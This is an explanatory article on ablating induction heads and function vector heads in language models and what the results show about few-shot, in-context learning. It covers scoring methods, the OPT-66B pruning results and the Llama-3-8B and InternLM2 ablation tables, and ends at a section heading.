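# Ablating induction heads in pretrained language models: effects on few-shot accuracy

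## What induction heads and function vector heads are, and how they are found

A language model can often learn a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers disagree about which of the model's components are responsible. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, disabled a small set of components called induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and accuracy on pattern-recognition tasks fell close to chance. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared twelve models of up to 7 billion parameters and concluded that learning from examples depends mainly on a different set of components called function vector heads.

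A prompt for this kind of experiment might look as follows, with a tab between each country and its capital:

```
France    Paris
Japan     Tokyo
Peru      Lima
Kenya
```

The right continuation is Nairobi. The prompt contains neither an instruction nor the word Nairobi, so the model has to infer from three pairs that a capital should come next, then recall the right one from training. This is a three-shot prompt; a zero-shot prompt would contain only the last line. Few-shot accuracy is the share of new queries that a model answers correctly after seeing examples like these. Yin and Steinhardt used ten examples per prompt, while Crosbie and Shutova used five or ten for most of their pattern tasks. Both papers then used ablation, which means disabling a component to see what the model can no longer do.

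### Why a single head can be removed

All the models in this dispute are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token's position. Every layer adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. For layer $\ell$ the sum is

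$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after the layer, $m_\ell$ is the output of the layer's multilayer perceptron (a block that processes each position separately), and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the layer's $j$-th attention head.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights that add up to one across that position and all earlier ones. It then combines information from those positions in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the running total. Separate parameters determine where a head attends and what it writes as a result, which matters for how researchers score heads.

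Transformers are usually described as concatenating the outputs of all the heads in a layer and multiplying the result by one large matrix, which obscures the fact that the layer's output is a sum over heads. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that splitting this matrix into one block per head and adding the separate results gives exactly the same output. An experimenter can therefore replace a single head's term $a_{\ell j}$ with zeros or with an average and leave the other heads in that layer unchanged. Later layers receive the altered total, so the damage can spread, and the results depend on the choice of replacement. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32), so removing 1% of them means removing about ten.

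### The induction circuit

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in a two-layer toy transformer without multilayer perceptrons. If token B followed token A earlier in a text, an induction head makes B more likely to come next when A appears again. Researchers write this rule as `[A][B] … [A] → [B]`. In Crosbie and Shutova's example, a text contains "vintage cars" and later "vintage", and the head promotes "cars".

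The circuit needs two heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the token immediately before it and writes information about that token into the residual stream. In "vintage cars", the position of "cars" then also carries the information that "vintage" came before it.

The induction head is in a later layer. Like any head, it sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can attend to. At the second "vintage", the query matches the key at "cars", because that key carries the information that the previous token was "vintage". The head therefore attends to "cars", and its output raises the score of "cars" as the next token. Attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token is called prefix matching, and raising the attended token's score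 is called copying.

One-layer transformers do not form induction heads because a head working alone compares only the token at the current position with the token at the other position. How strongly it attends to "cars" cannot depend on the token before "cars" without an earlier head, which can copy that information to the position of "cars". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs that GPT-2 also has a second version of the circuit, in which the earlier head passes on the position number of the first "vintage" and the induction head shifts that number forward by one.

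The circuit does not depend on what the tokens mean. When Elhage and colleagues gave their toy model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, the induction heads still attended to the right continuation. When the current token has not appeared before, these heads attend to the marker at the start of the text and contribute nothing.

### The prefix-matching score

Researchers can identify the circuit in a two-layer toy model from its weights, but they cannot yet do this routinely in a model with a thousand heads and multilayer perceptrons between the attention layers. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour, as heads that show both prefix matching and copying on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The tokens have to be random because in ordinary text a head might attend to a plausible next word for some other reason.

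The prefix-matching score measures the attention half. The simplest version repeats a sequence of $N$ random tokens once, which gives $2N$ positions. Writing $a_{i,j}$ for the weight that a head at position $i$ gives to position $j$, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a formula that amounts to the following, with $k$ counting along the second copy of the sequence:

$$\text{score} = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} a_{N+k,\,k+1}$$

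For example, if $N = 5$, the sequence could be A B C D E A B C D E. For the second A, at position 6, the formula uses the head's attention weight on the first B, at position 2. For the second B, it uses the weight on the first C, and so on up to the second D. If the four weights are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 (invented numbers), the head's score is their average, 0.8. A head scores 0 if it always attends to the previous token, or if it always attends to the earlier copy of the current token, which is one position before the correct one. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the current and all earlier tokens scores about 0.14 here, and much less on sequences of realistic length.

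Studies compute the score for induction heads in different ways. Crosbie and Shutova drew 50 random tokens, excluding the 4% most common and the 4% least common, repeated the sequence four times, and averaged the score over five such sequences. Yin and Steinhardt also used 50 random tokens, but repeated them once and averaged over 1,000 sequences; they call the result the induction score. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads score 0.3 or more on Crosbie and Shutova's version, and the highest reach 0.98. The scores form a continuum with no natural cut-off, so each study chooses its own. Crosbie and Shutova ablated the top 1% and the top 3% of heads, while Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% as their representative set and ablated from 1% to 20%.

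A high prefix-matching score does not establish that a head copies anything. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledged that the score is a proxy and that confirming a true induction head requires mechanistic verification. They defended omitting the copying test by arguing that many heads of little relevance also copy strongly, which makes prefix matching more informative. There is some evidence that the omission has a drawback. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces induction heads back to the training examples that produced them, reports that a probe of a head's attention alone was worse than a probe of the whole head at finding the examples that promote induction. That is a different use of the score from ranking heads for removal, but it does suggest that two heads with equal prefix-matching scores can differ in what they write.

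### Function vectors and the FV score

The search for function vector heads started from few-shot tasks. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first ran a test on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They gave it many prompts with examples of antonyms, averaged the residual stream at the last token after layer 12, and added that average to the residual stream on a zero-shot prompt, which had a single word and no examples. The model then produced the word's opposite 24.3% of the time. The average evidently contained some information about the task, so the next step was to find out which heads put it there.

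Their method assigns every head a score in three steps. Country to capital serves as the example.

1. Run the model on correct prompts and record the head's output at the last token, where the model is about to predict the answer. Todd and colleagues used 100 prompts per task, each with ten examples. Average the outputs. The individual countries differ from prompt to prompt, so the average mostly keeps what the prompts have in common.
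2. Make new prompts in which the answers are shuffled, so that France goes with Lima, Japan with Paris and Peru with Tokyo, and Kenya again comes last. Note the probability that the model gives to Nairobi. Say it is 0.20.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again, but replace this one head's output with the average from the first step. If Nairobi's probability rises to 0.24, the head's effect on this prompt is 0.04.

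In symbols, with $\tilde p$ for a shuffled prompt, $y$ for the right answer, $f(\tilde p)[y]$ for the probability of that answer, and $\bar a^{\,t}$ for the head's average output on correct prompts for task $t$, the effect is

$$f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{\,t})[y] \;-\; f(\tilde p)[y]$$

A head's FV score is the mean of this difference over many shuffled prompts and many tasks. Todd and colleagues call it the average indirect effect; "FV score" is Yin and Steinhardt's term. For GPT-J, the mean covers 18 tasks with 25 shuffled prompts each, and in every task the model must produce the answer rather than copy it from the prompt.

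Even the highest FV scores are low, at about 0.053 in GPT-J, 0.047 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 0.037 in the 70-billion version. This is understandable because the intervention repairs one head while several hundred others still process the wrong labels. The shuffled prompt also still contains useful information. On six representative tasks, GPT-J answered 39.1% of questions correctly with shuffled labels, against 5.5% with no examples, presumably because a list of countries and capitals reveals much of the task even when the pairs are wrong. The FV score therefore measures only what a head contributes when the pairs are correct, beyond what it contributes when they are shuffled. A head that signals only what sort of word should come next may work equally well on shuffled prompts, and would then score zero.

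To build a function vector, Todd and colleagues took the heads with the highest FV scores, ten in GPT-J and up to a hundred in the largest Llama 2, and summed their average outputs for a task. They added the sum to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model. When the prompt contained no examples, adding the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy on the six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The vector also works in ordinary prose. With the country-capital vector added, GPT-J continues "When you think of Netherlands," by mentioning Amsterdam instead of tulips and windmills.

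Todd and colleagues infer that a function vector triggers a computation in the layers above it and does not itself contain the answer. The vector does more than steer the model towards certain words, such as the names of capitals, because the same vector produces antonyms in both directions. A constant shift between word representations could not do this. If adding a fixed vector $v$ to the representation of "big" gave "small", and adding it to "small" gave "big", then $2v$ would have to be zero, and so would $v$. The function vector also loses nearly all its effect when added in the last layers.

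Later work has applied the method to newer models and examined how each example contributes to the vector. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) describes function vectors from Qwen3 and Gemma 3, built from 16 heads in the 4-billion-parameter models and 80 in the largest Gemma. The attempt to use these vectors to make Gemma 3 perform tasks zero-shot had not yet succeeded. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated each example's contribution by blocking the last token's attention to the other examples. In Gemma 2 2B, a weighted sum of these contributions came close to the vector for the whole prompt. On this account, FV heads combine information about the task that they draw from each example separately.

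### Two rankings that rest on different evidence

The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends on meaningless text, with no task, right answer or intervention involved. The FV score measures how a head's output affects right answers to few-shot prompts. If a study ablates the top heads by each score and then measures few-shot accuracy, it tests the FV heads, but not the induction heads, on the kind of prompt used to select them. This selection alone should make the FV heads look somewhat more important.

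This does not determine the result of ablation in advance. Inserting a head's output into a bad prompt shows that the output can help, but not that the model needs it, since other heads may supply the same information. Removing the output from a good prompt tests whether the model can do without it. Yin and Steinhardt also scored heads on one set of tasks and tested the ablations on another. For induction heads, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) warns that a high prefix-matching score does not by itself show that a head matters for in-context learning, and it also uses ablation to test this.

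Tests on random tokens may also miss heads that do something like induction on real tasks. Todd and colleagues found that GPT-J's top ten FV heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would, but only three of the ten also have high prefix-matching scores. The other seven may work by a different mechanism, or they may match patterns too abstract to appear in random tokens, and the scores don't show which.

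*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) proposes ranking heads by how much their output on task prompts differs from their expected output on general text. This ranking still uses few-shot prompts, but it requires no intervention and no right answer, so it may allow a less lopsided comparison.

### The hypothesis of 2022

Olsson and colleagues conjectured that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large transformers. Literal copying cannot produce an answer that is absent from the prompt, such as Nairobi, so the conjecture relies on a looser form of the rule, in which the head finds something similar to the current token and promotes something similar to what followed it. They showed a few heads that appear to work this way, though they called these cases anecdotal. One, in a 40-layer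 model, had a prefix-matching score of 0.94 on random tokens. It also directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right category on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the first word is a month or a colour, the second is an animal or a fruit, and the number labels the combination.

The broader evidence came from tracking 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a narrow window early in training, during which the model also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Changing the architecture to make induction heads easier to form made this improvement happen earlier, and let it occur even in one-layer models. Ablating induction heads in small models removed much of the ability, and nearly all of it in small models without multilayer perceptrons.

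Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their full-scale models, where testing every head takes far more compute, and they rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as "medium" and correlational. They measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of an ordinary text than the 50th. This difference rose to roughly 0.4 nats, which corresponds to giving the correct token about one and a half times the probability. They chose this measure because it does not depend on a selection of tasks, though they knew that most researchers used "in-context learning" to mean learning from solved examples. Their experiments did not test whether a large model without its induction heads could still name the capital of Kenya after three examples.

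## What pruning the heads of OPT-66B showed

The first large-scale evidence on few-shot tasks came from Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*. They studied OPT-66B, Meta's open replica of GPT-3 and then the largest publicly available model of its type. When they removed its attention heads in stages, starting with those that mattered least to the tasks, average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads were gone. The heads that mattered most overlapped with the induction heads. Papers on both sides of the later dispute cite this work, although it did not include the experiment at issue, removing the induction heads first.

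### Scoring 4,608 heads at once

The direct way to measure a head's importance is to remove it and see how far accuracy falls. OPT-66B has 64 layers of 72 heads, or 4,608 heads. Bansal and colleagues wanted scores for 14 tasks, each with zero, one and five examples in the prompt, so removing each head in turn would have taken 4,608 × 14 × 3 = 193,536 evaluation runs. They judged this infeasible and used direct removal only to score the model's 64 multilayer perceptrons.

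For the heads they adapted a shortcut from Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*. Suppose that a dial $\xi_h$ multiplies the output of head $h$. The dial stands at 1 in the intact model, and turning it to 0 removes the head. The importance score is the steepness with which the model's loss changes when the dial first moves away from 1:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left|\frac{\partial L(y \mid x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left|A_h^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L(y \mid x)}{\partial A_h}\right|$$

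Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the right answer, $A_h$ is the head's output, and $L$ is the loss, the average negative log probability that the model assigns to the tokens of the right answer. The second form follows from the chain rule. It saves so much work because one backward pass, as used in training, gives $\partial L/\partial A_h$ for every head at once, so a single run over a dataset scores all 4,608 heads.

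With invented numbers, if turning the dial down by 1% raises the loss by 0.002, the head's score on that prompt is 0.2. The score estimates that removing the head entirely would change the loss by 0.2, assuming the loss keeps changing at the same rate until the dial reaches zero.

Because the importance score uses an absolute value, a head that pushes the model towards wrong answers can score as high as one that helps. "Important" here means influential, whether helpful or harmful. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial because positive and negative effects on different examples would otherwise cancel out.

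A low score also does not show that the model can always do without the head, because the score measures each head's importance while all the others are still working. When Michel and colleagues removed the encoder heads of a translation model one at a time, only 8 of 96 removals made a statistically significant difference, and half of those improved the translations. Yet they could prune only about 20% of the whole model's heads together before quality suffered, and about 40% in BERT, an older language model. The score was still useful for choosing which heads to prune, and gave better results than ranking them by the damage from removing each one alone.

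Direct scoring has since become more practical, at least for some models. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) masks each head in turn and records the rise in loss. Most heads in layers 15 to 27 scored near zero, whereas Bansal and colleagues found the important heads of OPT-66B clustered in its middle layers. The two studies used different scoring methods, tasks and models, so we can't tell which of these explains the contrast, but it is a reason not to assume that other models have their important heads in the same layers as OPT-66B.

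### Removing the least important heads first

The 14 tasks were standard tests of question answering, common sense and reading. In COPA, for example, the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event. For each task and each number of examples, Bansal and colleagues sorted the heads by importance, set the outputs of the lowest 10% to zero, measured accuracy, removed the next 10%, and so on, without recomputing the importance scores between steps. They acknowledged that this procedure is not the best possible and tends to underestimate how much of a model one can remove.

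With a separate ranking for each task, average accuracy stayed roughly level until about 70% of the heads were gone, or some 3,200 of them. On two tasks, WSC and CB, zero-shot accuracy was actually higher at that point than in the full model. Bansal and colleagues also pruned with a common ranking, averaged over the tasks, and gave the resulting accuracies as whole percentages:

| Heads removed | No examples | One example | Five examples |
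|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57 | 57 | 59 |
| 20% | 57 | 57 | 58 |
| 40% | 57 | 57 | 58 |
| 50% | 57 | 57 | 58 |
| 60% | 56 | 56 | 57 |
| 70% | 53 | 50 | 53 |

By this count, accuracy stays level up to 60% pruning, and the next step lowers it by three to six points. This drop is more serious than it looks, because even a badly damaged model scores above zero on multiple-choice tasks. With half of its multilayer perceptrons removed and all of its heads intact, OPT-66B still averaged 38% on five-shot prompts. If 38% is the floor, the fall from 59% to 53% is more than a quarter of the accuracy the model could lose.

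The top row of the table matters more here because five examples raised the full model's accuracy by only about two points, and one example did not raise it at all. OPT-66B could evidently do most of these tasks without learning anything from the prompt. A pruned model that had lost all ability to learn from examples could therefore still have scored about 57%. That score would not have distinguished it from a model that had kept the ability, although the country-and-capital prompt would have.

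The study measured few-shot accuracy on tasks where the gain from examples was close to zero. At 70% pruning the gain disappeared, and the model scored 53% both with five examples and with none. But a two-point change between rounded averages is weak evidence, and the two figures come from different rankings, so different sets of heads survived the pruning.

Bansal and colleagues also did not report a random-head control, so the stretch where accuracy stayed level is not enough to tell how much the ranking of heads contributed. Later work on smaller models suggests that it mattered a great deal. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) pruned GPT-2-XL and Pythia models, choosing heads that were redundant for LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Accuracy on that test held steady or rose slightly, whereas random pruning cut GPT-2-XL's accuracy from 61% to 20%.

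### How far the rankings agree

If a common set of heads were responsible for in-context learning, rankings from different tasks should be similar. Bansal and colleagues compared them with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. With five examples in the prompt, the correlations between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.47. The lowest all involved ReCoRD, a reading test with long passages; without it, the range was 0.27 to 0.47. Every correlation was statistically significant, but with 4,608 heads, even a correlation of 0.04 would have been significant.

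Rankings for different tasks agreed more closely on the most important heads than on the overall order. In the zero-shot setting, the rankings for ReCoRD and COPA had a correlation of only 0.13, but 71% of the heads in the top 30% for one were also in the top 30% for the other, compared with 30% expected by chance. Pruning heads by ReCoRD's ranking did little harm to accuracy on COPA until half the heads were gone. With 70% removed, accuracy had dropped sharply, though this penalty was smaller with one example in the prompt and disappeared with five. Bansal and colleagues took the last result as a sign that the important heads converge across tasks when the prompt contains examples.

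They also tested the common ranking on two tasks that weren't used to make it. On MathQA, a set of math word problems, it did nearly as well as MathQA's own ranking. But accuracy stayed between 20% and 26% throughout, and guessing among the five options gives 20%. On LAMBADA, where the model had far more accuracy to lose, the common ranking did noticeably worse than LAMBADA's own.

For a given task, the rankings of heads by importance with one and five examples had an average correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.39 between zero and one example and 0.37 between zero and five. Bansal and colleagues noted that the two few-shot rankings were the most alike, as one would expect, but the differences are tiny. If some heads mattered mainly for learning from examples, they should rise in the ranking once examples appear, and the zero-shot ranking should correlate much less with the other two than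 they do with each other. The importance score in OPT-66B therefore probably reflects mostly general processing that the model needs with or without examples, such as reading the question and recalling facts.

### The overlap with induction heads

To study the link to induction, Bansal and colleagues gave every head a prefix-matching score and a copying score. They measured prefix matching on 100 sequences of 25 to 223 random tokens, each repeated four times. Crosbie and Shutova later adapted this procedure. To measure copying, Bansal and colleagues fed random tokens directly into each head and calculated how much its output raised the score of the token it attended to most, relative to the other tokens it could attend to.

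A few heads, all in layer 31 or above, had high prefix-matching scores. More heads had high copying scores, and most of these were in layer 41 or above. Bansal and colleagues considered the few heads that scored high on both to be plausible induction heads.

They then added up the prefix-matching scores of all heads to get the model's total capacity for prefix matching, and tracked how much of it remained as they pruned heads, starting with the least important. Most of it remained after they had pruned 20% of the heads, and it fell steeply only after 40%. If importance were unrelated to prefix matching, pruning 40% of the heads would have removed about 40% of the total. The heads least important to the tasks were therefore poor at prefix matching. Total copying capacity, in contrast, fell steadily from the start, so even unimportant heads could copy to some extent.

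Two further details support a connection with few-shot learning in particular. Heads that were important with examples in the prompt generally had higher prefix-matching scores than heads that were important without them. The overlap also varied by task and was closer for HellaSwag and ReCoRD than for OpenBookQA. Bansal and colleagues concluded that induction heads can do more sophisticated work than literal copying. Amazon Science's summary for general readers, *Do large language models really need all those layers?*, adds that the overlap holds "to varying degrees" and that other heads also have such abilities.

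### What the overlap leaves open

Bansal and colleagues wrote in their limitations section that "we do not claim a causal link", and their design could not have established one. They removed the least important heads first, so most of the strongest induction heads were still in place while accuracy held up. By the time they had removed many of those, they had also removed thousands of other heads, so no one could tell which removals lowered accuracy.

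The overlap has several possible explanations. The important heads may matter because they perform induction. They may instead matter because they perform another function that the tasks need, with their prefix matching on random tokens being incidental. Layer may also contribute to the overlap, since both kinds of score depend on it and Bansal and colleagues did not compare induction heads with other heads from the same layers.

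Total prefix-matching capacity declined steeply once pruning passed 40%, but five-shot accuracy fell by only a point between 40% and 60%. This is weaker evidence against dependence on induction than it seems, because the total includes thousands of weak scores and can fall a long way while the strong induction heads remain. A head that spreads its attention evenly would score about 0.01 on these sequences, so 4,000 such heads would contribute as much to the total as 50 strong induction heads scoring 0.8.

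Other parts of a model can also make up for missing heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed Llama 3.1 8B's top retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the prompt, and changes in the remaining components restored part of the lost output. Accuracy can therefore hold steady after pruning even if the removed heads were useful in the intact model.

Bansal and colleagues saw the spare heads as a sign that OPT-66B was undertrained. They may be right, but Michel and colleagues also found spare heads in smaller models, and a head that contributes nothing to 14 multiple-choice tests may still be needed for something else.

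Some later papers describe the study inaccurately. Crosbie and Shutova correctly noted that it did not directly assess what induction heads contribute. But Yin and Steinhardt, who take the opposite side, cite it among studies showing that removing induction heads significantly lowers few-shot accuracy, which it did not test. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) misreports the pruning order as ascending copying score instead of ascending importance, and infers from the steady decline that nearly all heads can copy. With the actual order, the decline shows only that copying is largely unrelated to importance.

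Work from 2026 comes closer to the missing experiment by ablating induction heads directly. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) did so in OPT-125M, a much smaller relative of OPT-66B. Zeroing the single top induction head harmed the completion of repeated text far more than zeroing random heads did, but that task tests copying, where induction heads ought to matter. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* measured few-shot performance on 19 tasks after ablating either induction heads or FV heads. Removing FV heads did more harm in all three models compared. Induction heads mattered more in the two models with unusual designs than in the third. One of those two gained layers during training, and the other runs the same layers repeatedly.

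## The view that few-shot learning depends on induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova removed the strongest induction heads first, an experiment that Bansal and colleagues had not run. Their paper came out as a preprint in 2024 and in the proceedings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in April 2025. It is still the main evidence that pretrained models need induction heads to learn from examples. It is persuasive largely because the models could not do its central tasks at all without examples.

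### Removing the strongest heads first

Besides Llama-3-8B, Crosbie and Shutova tested InternLM2-20B, which has 48 layers of 48 heads. They chose it because it is good at finding a single fact in a long text, a task that resembles what an induction head does. They ablated the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, which is about 10 or 31 heads in Llama and about 23 or 69 in InternLM2.

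The experiment used mean ablation, which replaces each ablated head's output with that head's average output over a set of texts. The set contained 500 texts of 3,000 tokens each, made by joining passages from MNLI, a dataset covering ten genres of written and spoken English. Because the average stayed the same whatever the prompt contained, an ablated head could no longer pass on anything about the examples.

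For the random-head control, they removed as many randomly chosen heads from each layer as they had removed induction heads. The choice of layers cannot explain a difference between the two ablations, though it might have in the OPT-66B study. Each result for the pattern tasks is an average over three random selections of examples. The control results also average over three random selections of heads, for a total of nine runs each.

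### Letter patterns and word pairs

In the repetition task, the model has to distinguish four-letter sequences that repeat a pair of letters from random ones. After a short instruction to classify the sequences, a prompt might look like this:

```
K T K T:Foo
B W R N:Bar
G S G S:Foo
D L P H:Bar
M V M V:
```

The right answer is Foo. Two similar tasks use other patterns. In the recursion task, the last three letters are the same, as in V D D D, and in the centre-embedding task, five letters read the same in both directions, as in X B V B X.

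The word tasks use pairs of categories that rarely go together in ordinary text:

```
mango tiger:Foo
desk nurse:Bar
plum horse:Foo
stool pilot:Bar
lemon rabbit:
```

Here a fruit paired with an animal is labeled Foo, and a piece of furniture paired with a profession is labeled Bar. A second set pairs vegetables with vehicles, and body parts with musical instruments. Crosbie and Shutova made a harder version with four labels, in which fruits and furniture can each go with either animals or professions, so the model needs both words to determine the label, whereas the first word is enough in the two-label version.

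Simple copying cannot solve any of these tasks. An induction head at the final colon attends to the labels that follow earlier colons. If it matched only the colon, it would attend to the Foo and Bar labels about equally, which would not distinguish the right label from the wrong one. To do better, it has to attend more to the labels of sequences that resemble the new one. In the two-label word tasks, the researchers prevented exact word matches from helping by excluding examples that shared a word with the query, so "mango monkey" could not be an example for the query "mango shark". Success therefore requires the looser kind of matching that Olsson and colleagues had conjectured.

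The labels Foo and Bar have no meaning in the task until the examples supply one, and without examples both models scored close to chance, about 50%. A model's answer is whichever of the two labels it assigns the higher probability, so even a badly damaged model gets about half the answers right. Any accuracy above that comes from the prompt. OPT-66B gained only about two points from five examples on its tasks, whereas Llama-3-8B gained about 41 points from ten examples on the repetition task.

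### Accuracy after ablation

The table gives accuracy in percent for the letter tasks and for the word tasks with fruits, animals, furniture and professions.

| Model and task | Examples | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 10 | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, recursion | 10 | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
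| Llama-3-8B, centre-embedding | 10 | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 5 | 83.1 | 72.1 | 82.1 | 51.6 | 78.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 10 | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, four labels | 20 | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 10 | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, recursion | 10 | 88.5 | 70.3 | 87.1 | 67.5 | 85.1 |
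| InternLM2-20B, centre-embedding | 10 | 75.3 | 60.1 | 74.3 | 60.2 | 70.7 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 5 | 76.8 | 66.5 | 76.1 | 61.5 | 77.6 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 10 | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, four labels | 20 | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

On the repetition task, removing about ten induction heads cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 91.3% to 59.7%. The model lost roughly three-quarters of its advantage over the 50% expected from guessing, compared with about an eighth when random heads were removed from the same layers. Removing 3% of its heads, again induction heads, left Llama within three points of chance on all three letter tasks.

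With ten examples, the word pairs show an even clearer difference between removing induction heads and removing random ones, but only when 3% of heads are removed. Llama lost 30 points without the induction heads, compared with about one point when random heads were removed. On the second set of word pairs, removing induction heads lowered its accuracy by 32.2 points. (Crosbie and Shutova write that the largest loss in this setting was 18.3 points, but that number comes from the attention knockout experiment described below.) The model still scored 69.4% without its top 31 induction heads, well above chance, so it had some other way to use the examples. With only 1% of heads removed, it lost about three points here, compared with 11 when it had five examples, which suggests that additional examples can partly make up for missing heads when the task is easy.

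InternLM2 lost less accuracy than Llama. Its accuracy on the repetition task fell to 73.4% with 1% of heads removed, and by only another point with 3% removed. It kept more than half of the gain from the examples. The exception was the four-label task, where accuracy fell from 77.3% to 41.3% with 3% removed, nearly as low as in Llama. Random guessing on that task gives 25%.

The few-shot learning that survived ablation in InternLM2 may depend on other mechanisms, or the prefix-matching score may have missed some of the heads that take part in induction. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) supports the second possibility, at least for literal copying. It groups heads into communities using only the model's weights, then measures how much better the model predicts the second copy of a block of random tokens than the first. Removing the community that contained the induction heads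 eliminated almost all of this advantage, but the five heads that behaved like induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of it. The other heads in the community had almost no effect when removed one at a time. The ablation gave similar results in six models from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B. If other heads also contribute to induction in InternLM2, ablating only its top-ranked heads would understate how much it depends on induction.

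### Ordinary tasks with ordinary and meaningless labels

Letter puzzles are artificial, so Crosbie and Shutova also used seven standard classification tasks. These included SST-2 (whether a film review is positive), SUBJ (whether a sentence expresses an opinion), ETHOS (whether a comment is hate speech), RTE (whether one statement follows from another) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). They ran each task with ordinary labels such as Yes and No, and again with Foo and Bar.

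With ordinary labels the results were mixed. Removing induction heads equal to 1% of Llama's heads lowered ten-shot accuracy on SUBJ by 14 points, compared with 1.5 for random heads, and on RTE by 6.8 points, compared with 2.1. Without those induction heads, the model scored 72.6% on RTE with ten examples, barely more than the 71.1% that the intact model scored with none. But on BoolQ and ETHOS, removing random heads lowered accuracy slightly more than removing induction heads. The paper also reports these results as percentage changes in the accuracy gained from examples, and when that gain is small, a small change in accuracy can be a large percentage of it.

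Replacing the labels with Foo and Bar made the losses much larger. The table gives accuracy in percent with ten examples. A dash marks tasks left out because examples did not help with ordinary labels.

| Model and task | Ordinary labels, intact | Ordinary labels, top 1% removed | Foo/Bar, intact | Foo/Bar, top 1% removed | Foo/Bar, random 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SST-2 | 94.6 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 70.7 | 93.0 |
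| Llama-3-8B, SUBJ | 74.7 | 60.7 | 69.8 | 49.7 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, ETHOS | 80.2 | 79.8 | 70.3 | 51.4 | 62.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, RTE | 87.2 | 83.6 | 80.1 | 61.7 | 77.7 |
| InternLM2-20B, ETHOS | 82.6 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 68.3 | 76.7 |
| InternLM2-20B, SUBJ | 81.4 | 73.5 | 64.9 | 51.3 | 62.6 |
| InternLM2-20B, BoolQ | – | – | 80.7 | 70.1 | 79.5 |
| InternLM2-20B, SST-2 | – | – | 94.1 | 93.4 | 93.9 |

On SST-2, the intact Llama model classified reviews equally well with either kind of label, at about 94%. Removing the same ten induction heads lowered its accuracy by two points when the labels were Positive and Negative, and by 23 when they were Foo and Bar. The damaged model could evidently still recognise a positive review, but it was less able to use the prompt to work out which word stood for positive. This is roughly what the view predicts, since it holds that the heads matter when the model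 has to learn something from the examples and matter little otherwise.

InternLM2's results on SST-2 do not fit this view. The model also had to learn from the examples whether Foo or Bar meant positive, yet it lost less than one point with 1% of its heads removed and less than two with 3% removed. It could therefore learn an arbitrary label without its 69 strongest induction heads, at least for sentiment. Llama also kept some of this ability, since its 70.7% accuracy is well above chance and removing 3% of its heads lowered it no further. Crosbie and Shutova took this as a sign that the responsible heads are among those with the highest scores, but it could also mean that the remaining ability does not depend on induction heads.

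### Blocking the pattern and leaving the head

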